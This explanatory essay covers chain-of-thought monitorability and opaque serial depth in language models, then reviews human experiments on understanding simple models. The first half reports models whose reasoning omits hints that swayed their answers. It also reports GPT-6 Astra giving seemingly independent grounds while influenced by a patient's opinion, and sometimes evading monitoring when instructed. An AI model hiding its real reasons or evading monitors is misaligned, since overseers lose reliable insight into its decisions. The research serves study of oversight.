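All of this concerns a single token. To write a sentence, a program uses the model's probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text:

y₁ = f(x; w), then y₂ = f(x, y₁; w), then y₃ = f(x, y₁, y₂; w)

A language model makes 500 passes through the same weights to write an answer of 500 tokens. Each pass can be divided into inputs, middle and output, but the division is different for the whole answer, because each token is an output of one pass and an input to all the later ones. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) treats the whole process as one large circuit made of copies of the network, with the outputs of some copies wired to the inputs of others.

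The internal computation of the large circuit then includes intermediate results that people can read. Developers use this by training models to write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For example, returning "yes" if an odd number of thirty answers are "yes" involves an interaction among thirty inputs when a model does it in one step. A model that writes "odd" or "even" after each answer only has to combine the last word it wrote with the next answer. A reader can check every step and, if the result is wrong, find the line where the mistake happened.

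### How much a model can compute without writing

In a standard transformer, a long enough chain of steps, each depending on the one before, has to go through the text. Information within a pass only moves up through the layers. Later passes can use activations from earlier positions, but each layer receives only what lower layers produced. A result from the top of the network can therefore get back to the bottom only as a written token.

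Brown-Cohen and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, measure how long a chain can be before that happens, and call it opaque serial depth. They break the computation into simple operations with at most two numbers going in, then find the longest sequence of operations between one readable point and the next. Operations that can happen side by side don't add to the length. Adding eight numbers takes three rounds instead of seven, since a computer can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one. In their small example, a network with one input, two layers of four neurons and one output has a depth of 9:

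- The first layer takes 2 rounds, one to multiply by the weights and one for the non-linear function.
- The second takes 4, because each neuron also has to add up four numbers.
- The output takes 3, because it has no non-linear function.

Gemma 3, a family of Google's open models, has a calculated depth of at most 4,490 for the version with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the version with 27 billion. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 to the larger figure. These are upper limits because someone may yet find a shorter way to compute the same function.

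A depth of 11,662 still allows a lot of computation that the model doesn't write out. Combining the thirty answers in pairs takes only five rounds, so a transformer could in principle get the result without writing any intermediate text. Depth also doesn't limit how much computation happens in parallel, and it describes what an architecture allows, which may be far more than a trained model has learned to do.

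Somebody also has to decide which points are readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose that text counts if the model first learned its tokens by imitating human material and its builders haven't since added new kinds of token or given the old ones a different use. Builders can apply this test before training starts. The price is that text still counts as readable if later training turns it into gibberish. For an ordinary transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and S tokens of text, they estimate

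depth ≈ L · (4·log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

with the logarithms rounded up. Sixty layers, 4,096 numbers and 131,072 tokens give 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling d adds 240, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with written reasoning above 17,000, and the figure has grown slowly over the years.

### Reasoning in vectors

That slow growth depends on the model feeding its output back in as text. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 16 bits of information, and a vector of 4,096 numbers can carry thousands of times more. Some researchers have therefore built models that feed the network's last vector straight back in instead of a token. If nobody can read the vectors, the depths of all the passes add up, and a thousand such steps in the sixty-layer model would have a total depth of nearly 5 million.

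Looped transformers are a milder version. They run the same block of layers several times before producing any output, so running all sixty layers twice doubles the depth. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future* that OpenAI used this method in part of GPT-6 Astra, its leading model. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited its use to keep the model's reasoning legible. Sheffield and colleagues report that OpenAI's chief scientist said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Several experts Kahn quotes worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the idea further.

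Reasoning in vectors isn't always unreadable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model from 2026, starts with a block of random tokens and revises all of them together, in up to 48 steps. Between steps it passes on the current tokens and one vector for each position. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated its depth both ways:

| model | depth (upper limit) | compared with Gemma 4 |
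|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, the matching ordinary model | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, vectors readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, vectors unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

To find out which figure to believe, Engels and colleagues looked at what the vectors contain. Each vector is an average of the vocabulary's token vectors, weighted by the probability that the model gives each token. When they kept only the eight most probable tokens at each position and made the rest equally probable, the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. The tokens with substantial probability were mostly guesses at the word that ended up in that position or one nearby. A second model could also infer about as much from DiffusionGemma's text as from Gemma 4's.

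The lower figure therefore seems more accurate for this model, though Engels and colleagues warn that it depends heavily on how Google trained the model. Even when the snapshots are readable, the process is harder to follow than ordinary text, because later words can change earlier ones at every step.

### Whether the text reports what decided the answer

A chain of thought isn't guaranteed to show how the model got its answer, although people usually read it that way. The text is an output, and the result of the next pass may depend on that text, on information that isn't in it, or on both. Training does give some reason to expect the text to be accurate, since the model learned its words from people who mostly used them with their ordinary meanings.

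In the usual experiment, researchers add a hint to a question. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* puts a sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C" before a multiple-choice question, always naming an option that the model didn't choose without the hint. If the model switches to C, the hint presumably influenced its answer, and researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which the AI company Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with several types of hint. For some types, the reasoning acknowledged the hint as little as 25% of the time.

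The share of reasoning texts that count as faithful depends on how faithfulness is measured. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeats the test on open models. A language model classified 69.7% of the reasoning texts as faithful, while a second procedure, based partly on matching patterns of words, classified 82.6% of the same texts as faithful. For hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user, the two results differed by 43 percentage points. The paper also reports that, by a rough keyword count, GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning texts but in none of its final answers.

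*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the whole approach. It argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a text can mention a hint that had no influence. This seems right. If a hint leads the model to write arguments for C, and those arguments then produce the answer, the text omits the hint but still reports a real part of the process. However, someone checking whether a model has been swayed may need to know about the hint itself.

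Other experiments change the reasoning instead of the question. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts a sentence into the model's own reasoning, with an instruction to leave out an expected name and a reason for doing so. One example is an instruction to avoid Einstein because "his name has been co-opted by pseudo-scientific groups". These sentences affect the answer, but the models don't mention their influence. So the reasoning text can affect the answer even when the model's later explanation of that answer is unreliable. But *Why Models Know But Don't Say* describes work that read models' activations and found that some had settled on an answer early and kept writing reasoning that no longer made a difference.

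### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well an observer can infer what a model did from what it wrote. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests. Astra does a task, and a second model answers a question about it after seeing only the chain of thought, only the actions and final answer, or everything. The question may be about whether a planted hint changed the answer, which steps Astra took to solve a problem, or a property of the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

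Averaged over the tests, the second model learned less from Astra's chain of thought than from Sol's at most lengths of text. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing or almost nothing. Where both models wrote at length, the difference mostly disappeared, but not everywhere. In a test with health questions and a patient's opinion as the hint, the opinion shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave what looked like independent grounds for them. Oddly, its final answers in the same test cited the opinion more often than Sol's did. (When testers instructed it to, Astra could also sometimes evade monitoring.)

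Astra writes out less reasoning partly because it needs less of it to do a task. OpenAI found that with written reasoning switched off, Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models. OpenAI also cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which suggest that the length of the tasks Astra can do this way, measured by how long they take a person, may have grown about tenfold.

The cause is still in dispute. Sheffield and colleagues think a deeper architecture may have contributed, and that Astra could have two or three times the depth of OpenAI's previous models. Astra is also better at following instructions about how to word its reasoning, an ability that OpenAI found goes along with the ability to work without writing. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture does not explain this improvement. If the tenfold figure is roughly right, a two- or threefold increase in depth seems unlikely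 to account for all of it. A model can also learn to do more within the depth it already has, and a limit on depth would not reveal that.

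## Experiments on whether people understand simpler models better

Counts of inputs, rules, nonzero weights or operations describe only the model. To find out whether people understand a model better when these counts are low, researchers have to give people models and measure what they can do with them.

### Two inputs or eight, visible or hidden

The most direct test varied only how many inputs a model used and whether people could see its internal computation. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 people hired online. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't decide after seeing the data which results to count as tests.

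Participants estimated what apartments on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for, with help from a model. The smaller model was a weighted sum of two inputs:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For an apartment with one bathroom and 540 square feet, this gives $630,000, which participants saw rounded to $600,000. The larger model kept these three numbers and added weights for six more inputs: bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, the maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. For each model, some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price, which made four versions. Everyone saw the values of all eight inputs for each apartment.

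The six extra inputs made little difference to the predictions. Each model explained 82% of the variance in prices. For the ordinary apartments, the researchers chose only cases in which both models gave the same rounded price. People therefore got the same advice about these apartments whichever version they saw, so any difference in their behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

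In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and learned the real price each time. They then went through twelve more in three steps. They guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the real price. These answers measure three abilities:

- The gap between a person's guess and the model's prediction measures how well they can simulate the model.
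- The gap between their own estimate and the model's prediction measures how closely they follow it.
- On an apartment that the model badly overprices, a large gap between estimate and prediction means that they noticed something wrong and corrected for it.

The visible two-input model was the easiest to simulate. Its users' average error was about 0.9 standard deviations below that of the other groups, based on a rough conversion of the published statistics, which is a big effect (a standard deviation is the usual measure of how much people differ from one another). But showing the weights helped only when there were few of them. The visible eight-input model was the hardest of the four to simulate, harder even than the same model with its weights hidden. Its users also followed the model least and made the worst estimates of real prices. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues hadn't planned this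 comparison, but the same pattern appeared in their second experiment.

The researchers found no clear difference in how closely people followed the visible two-input model and the hidden eight-input one, though they had expected people to follow the visible one more closely. Doing so would have helped on ordinary apartments, where people's own estimates were worse than the model's. The experiment was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of $50,000, so any real effect is probably smaller than that. People with the visible two-input model said they were slightly more confident in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference wasn't significant when the researchers repeated the experiment.

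### One bedroom and three bathrooms

The last two apartments in the first experiment were chosen so that the models would overvalue them. Both models add $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. A second bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment is surely worth less than that, but a weighted sum can't make a bathroom's value depend on the number of bedrooms. One of the two apartments was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, and the two-input model valued it at about $1.2 million. The other was invented, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, and both models valued it at about $1.5 million.

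People who could see the model's weights were worse at spotting its mistake on the three-bathroom apartment, though seeing how a model works might be expected to help. Their estimates stayed closer to the inflated price than those of people who couldn't see the weights (p = 0.003, which means that if visibility made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise about three times in a thousand). The gap was about 0.2 standard deviations, much smaller than the advantage in simulating the two-input model.

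Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran a second experiment to check whether Manhattan prices had simply confused people. They divided every price by ten, to match typical American home prices, and got nearly the same results, with a somewhat larger gap on the three-bathroom apartment.

The evidence from the two-bathroom apartment is less clear. In both experiments, people who saw the weights made worse estimates of its real price, but they didn't stay significantly closer to the model's prediction. This is a little odd, because anyone whose estimate lies between the real and predicted prices must move away from one to get closer to the other. People who had no model did better on this apartment than people who had one, though they did much worse on ordinary apartments.

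### Whether the numbers distract people

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload. A person who is looking at weights and products may not notice that the apartment itself is strange.

Their third experiment pointed in this direction, although they had designed it for another purpose. Participants estimated all twelve prices before they knew that there would be a model. They then saw each apartment again, with the model's prediction and their own first estimate, and could revise it. The researchers calculated how far people moved towards the model:

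weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 gives the prediction a weight of 0.5. This measure also showed no significant difference between the visible two-input model and the hidden eight-input one. Labeling the hidden model's predictions "Model" or "Human Expert" made no significant difference either. But this time people who saw the model's weights corrected the large errors as well as everyone else. They had already looked at each apartment without the weights on the screen, so they may have noticed the bathrooms then.

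Another possible reason was that people tend to stay near a number they can see. In the first two experiments, participants could see their own guess of the model's prediction while they estimated the real price. Those who knew the weights had guessed the prediction accurately, so for the strange apartments they saw a number that was far too high. Those who didn't know the weights had apparently assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they saw a lower number. In the third experiment, everyone saw their own first estimate of the price instead.

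The fourth experiment was designed to distinguish between these explanations. It used only the two-input model and left out the step in which people guessed its prediction, so their guess was no longer on the screen. For the strange apartments, half of the participants saw a red message saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the message, people who could see the weights again did worse than those who couldn't, by about 0.35 standard deviations, so anchoring on their own guesses can't be the whole explanation. With the message, both groups corrected the price more and the difference between them almost disappeared.

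| experiment | people | simulating the visible two-input model | following it, compared with the hidden eight-input model | correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment when weights are visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: New York prices | 1,250 | easiest (p < 0.001) | no clear difference (p = 0.50) | worse (p = 0.003) |
| 2: prices divided by ten | 750 | easiest (p < 0.001) | no clear difference (p = 0.63) | worse (p < 0.001) |
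| 3: own estimates first | 1,000 | not tested | no clear difference (p = 0.38) | no clear difference (p = 0.85) |
| 4: without the message | 397 | not tested | not tested | worse (p < 0.001) |
| 4: with the message | 403 | not tested | not tested | no clear difference (p = 0.996) |

The evidence for overload is good but not conclusive. The fourth experiment included a second strange apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. With the message, the difference for this apartment was not significant either (p = 0.10), but some difference remained. A rough calculation from the published statistics, comparing the differences with and without the message, suggests that the message reduced the difference for the larger apartment (p of about 0.01), while the change for the smaller one could easily be chance (p of about 0.19).

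Overload also seems an odd explanation when the visible model contains only three numbers. The calculation may instead make the price look justified. Somebody who sees that three bathrooms contribute $1,050,000 has a reason to accept $1.5 million, and a message that the apartment is unusual would weaken that reason. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had noted beforehand that people might follow a model more if they understood how it reached its predictions. The results of the fourth experiment fit both this explanation and distraction, since the message would help in either case.

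Their practical suggestions make sense under either explanation. Software could warn users about unusual cases, ask for their own estimate before showing the model's, and hide the internal computation until somebody asks for it.

### Counting the steps

Simulatability, a person's ability to work out a model's output from its inputs in reasonable time, is the easiest kind of understanding to test. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) gave people short weighted sums to work out, and many people got the wrong answer.

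The 1,000 participants each received a decision tree, a logistic regression and a very small neural network. The models had two to five inputs with names like a and b, and returned "yes" or "no". The tree was shown as a diagram, and the other two as forms with blanks for each product and total, with one page for each layer of the network. Participants first worked out the output for one case. The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked for the new output. Participants could still see the earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them. The researchers analysed the answers of the 930 people who passed a simple addition test and said that they had really tried.

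| model | first case right | changed case right | both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| random guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

These numbers include lucky guesses, since a random guess is right half the time. If everyone who couldn't do the task guessed at random, only about 54% of people could simulate the trees, 27% the logistic regressions and 20% the networks. For the network's changed case, the result was statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

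The ranking agrees with common opinion about these models, but the way they were presented may explain part of it. People could follow the tree with a finger, while for the logistic regression they had to multiply decimals and negative numbers. They also had to finish by calculating 1 / (1 + 2.7^(−total)) and answer "yes" if the result was at least 0.5. This calculation was unnecessary, because the result is at least 0.5 exactly when the total is zero or more. Instructions to check the sign of the total instead would have described the same model and might have led to fewer mistakes.

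Slack and colleagues also wanted a measure of difficulty that works for every type of model, so they tried counting the operations a computer performs to get the output. At each branching point in a tree, the program looks up a value, checks whether it has reached an endpoint and makes a comparison, so the count depends on the length of the path a case takes and not on the size of the rest of the tree. In one of their trees, a case that passes five branching points takes 17 operations and a case that passes ten takes 32.

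People took longer as the number of operations increased, sometimes more than half an hour for a network. Accuracy fell clearly with the number of operations only for trees. A given logistic regression or network takes the same number of operations for every case, so there was less variation to study. The networks and logistic regressions also had no operation counts in common, so we can't tell whether people struggled with the networks because of the type of model or the number of operations. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which needed more than 100 operations, but they weren't given a tree or logistic regression of that length for comparison.

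### What kind of complexity slows people down

Two models can need the same number of steps and still differ in how hard they are to read. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied the complexity of rule sets in several ways to find out which mattered most. The rules described what imaginary aliens liked to eat in different circumstances, or which drugs suited their symptoms, so nobody could answer from prior knowledge. For example, if the weather is rainy and the alien is grumpy, it wants dairy or vegetables. Participants chose a suitable food or drug, checked a suggested one, or decided whether a change in the circumstances would affect the answer.

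Some of the rule sets included concepts, which are combinations of conditions that appear in more than one line. The average effects on the time people needed for a correct answer were:

| one more | extra seconds, food | extra seconds, drugs |
|---|---|---|
| line in the rule set | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| category in each line's conclusion | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| repetition of the conditions | 0.9 | 1.9 |

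Going from one concept to five therefore cost people about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten cost them eight or nine. The effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect of length was statistically clear in only one of the two settings. (The paper's text says that this was food, but its table points to drugs.)

People were also slower when a concept had a name. In some versions, a separate line defined the concept and the other lines referred to it by name. In others, the full combination of conditions appeared wherever it was needed, and participants answered 8 to 13 seconds faster. Lage and colleagues think the definitions may have made the rules harder to scan. They also mention an earlier study in which intermediate concepts that people recognised sometimes helped them simulate a program faster. A name probably saves effort only when the reader already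 knows what it stands for, as with the chunks in research on short-term memory, because otherwise the reader has to look it up.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. That may be because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, which would make people slow down on hard questions instead of getting them wrong. They also excluded everyone who failed the practice questions, and only 367 of the 900 people they recruited remained in the analysis. The result therefore applies to people who could already use such rules.

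A model's layout also affects how easily people understand it. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans et al., 2011) compared decision tables, binary trees, ordinary rules and oblique rules, whose conditions test weighted sums of several inputs. People were most accurate, fastest and most confident with tables, and voted them the easiest to use. But tables can't be recommended in general, because they grow so quickly with the number of inputs.

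In the same experiment, participants generally made more mistakes, answered more slowly and were less confident when the models were larger, though the effect was less clear on some tasks. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (Piltaver and colleagues, 2016) later reported a similar, clear relationship for decision trees.

### Longer rules that people find more convincing

People can use a rule without finding it believable. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) gives the example of a rule that is easy to apply but that nobody would believe: the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones.

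In a series of experiments on what makes rules plausible, 390 people made almost 3,000 judgements. To study length, the researchers showed participants pairs of rules, one short and one long, that covered about the same number of cases. The rules were about traffic accidents, the quality of life in cities, films and mushrooms. People know enough about these topics to understand a rule but usually not enough to check it. Participants said which rule seemed more plausible and how strongly they preferred it.

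Two rules that a program learned from the mushroom data illustrate the difference. Under the first, a mushroom is poisonous if it smells foul. Under the second, it is poisonous if it has a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, a single ring and a silky stalk above the ring. The first rule covers 2,160 mushrooms in the dataset and the second covers 2,192. Each is correct for every mushroom it covers in the dataset, but someone holding a mushroom can apply the first much more quickly.

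Fürnkranz and colleagues found no preference for short rules over long ones, and in two of the four subject areas they found a weak preference for the long ones. This is evidence against the idea that simplicity makes rules more plausible.

One reason people may find longer rules more plausible is that short rules often identify something without describing it. For example, a trunk is enough to identify an animal as an elephant, but it doesn't tell you the animal's size or what its skin, tusks and ears look like. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite earlier research in which medical experts found rules more plausible when they included extra facts that supported the conclusion, even though the rules worked without them. Another possible reason is the conjunction fallacy, people's tendency to judge two things together as more likely than one of them alone. The content of a rule also affects how people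 judge it. In an earlier study, people liked the rule that cities with many events are good to live in, but disliked one that required at least 18 bands and more than one airline founded in 2000.

The participants never had to apply the rules, so these findings don't contradict the evidence that people use smaller models faster and with fewer mistakes. They show why a developer shouldn't judge a model's clarity by how satisfied people are with its explanations. If two extra conditions make a rule more convincing without making it more accurate, they increase people's trust but not their understanding. The participants in Lage and colleagues' experiments rated the slower rule sets as harder, so ratings of effort may be more reliable than ratings of plausibility. But those participants were online workers who could earn more per hour by finishing quickly, which gave them another reason to prefer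 easy questions.

### Lay participants and small models

Most participants in these experiments were online workers who were new to the model and were paid a few dollars for the session. An estate agent might have noticed the third bathroom at once, whether or not the model's weights were shown. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues accept that experts, or other kinds of model, could give different results.

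Two of the experiments also deliberately removed prior knowledge by using inputs called a and b, or the food preferences of aliens. This fairly tests how well people follow instructions. But doctors found the asthma problem in the pneumonia model because they knew something about asthma. Helping people use what they already know to find such problems may be the most important benefit of readable models, and experiments with meaningless inputs can't measure it.

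In the apartment experiments, two reactions could have hidden a real preference for the simpler model. People with the two-input model could see six facts that it ignored, and may have thought it too crude to trust. The eight-input model had a negative weight for the total number of rooms, because that total is correlated with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, and some people may have thought the negative weight was a mistake.

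The models in these experiments were all tiny. Eight inputs is few for a lender's model and far fewer than an image classifier uses, and Slack and colleagues' participants were already failing at about 100 operations. No one could simulate a language model by hand, so experiments on language models have to set a different task. Yin and Neubig, for example, asked people to guess which words GPT-2 was more likely to predict, and explanations improved the guesses only slightly.

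Simulation is also an imperfect substitute for understanding, even in small models, because people can follow the steps of a calculation without knowing what the result means. In Slack and colleagues' experiment, people did somewhat better than chance when they calculated a network's output step by step, but not when they had to say what a small change to the input would do. People can also understand a model well without calculating any outputs, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did when they designed apartments that their model would misprice. They saw from the weight on bathrooms that the model would give absurd prices for apartments with few bedrooms, so they invented one with three bathrooms and 350 square feet. They point out that this would have been harder with a black box. The visible weights helped them because they had time to study the model and were looking for its faults,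 while their participants were trying to price one apartment after another.
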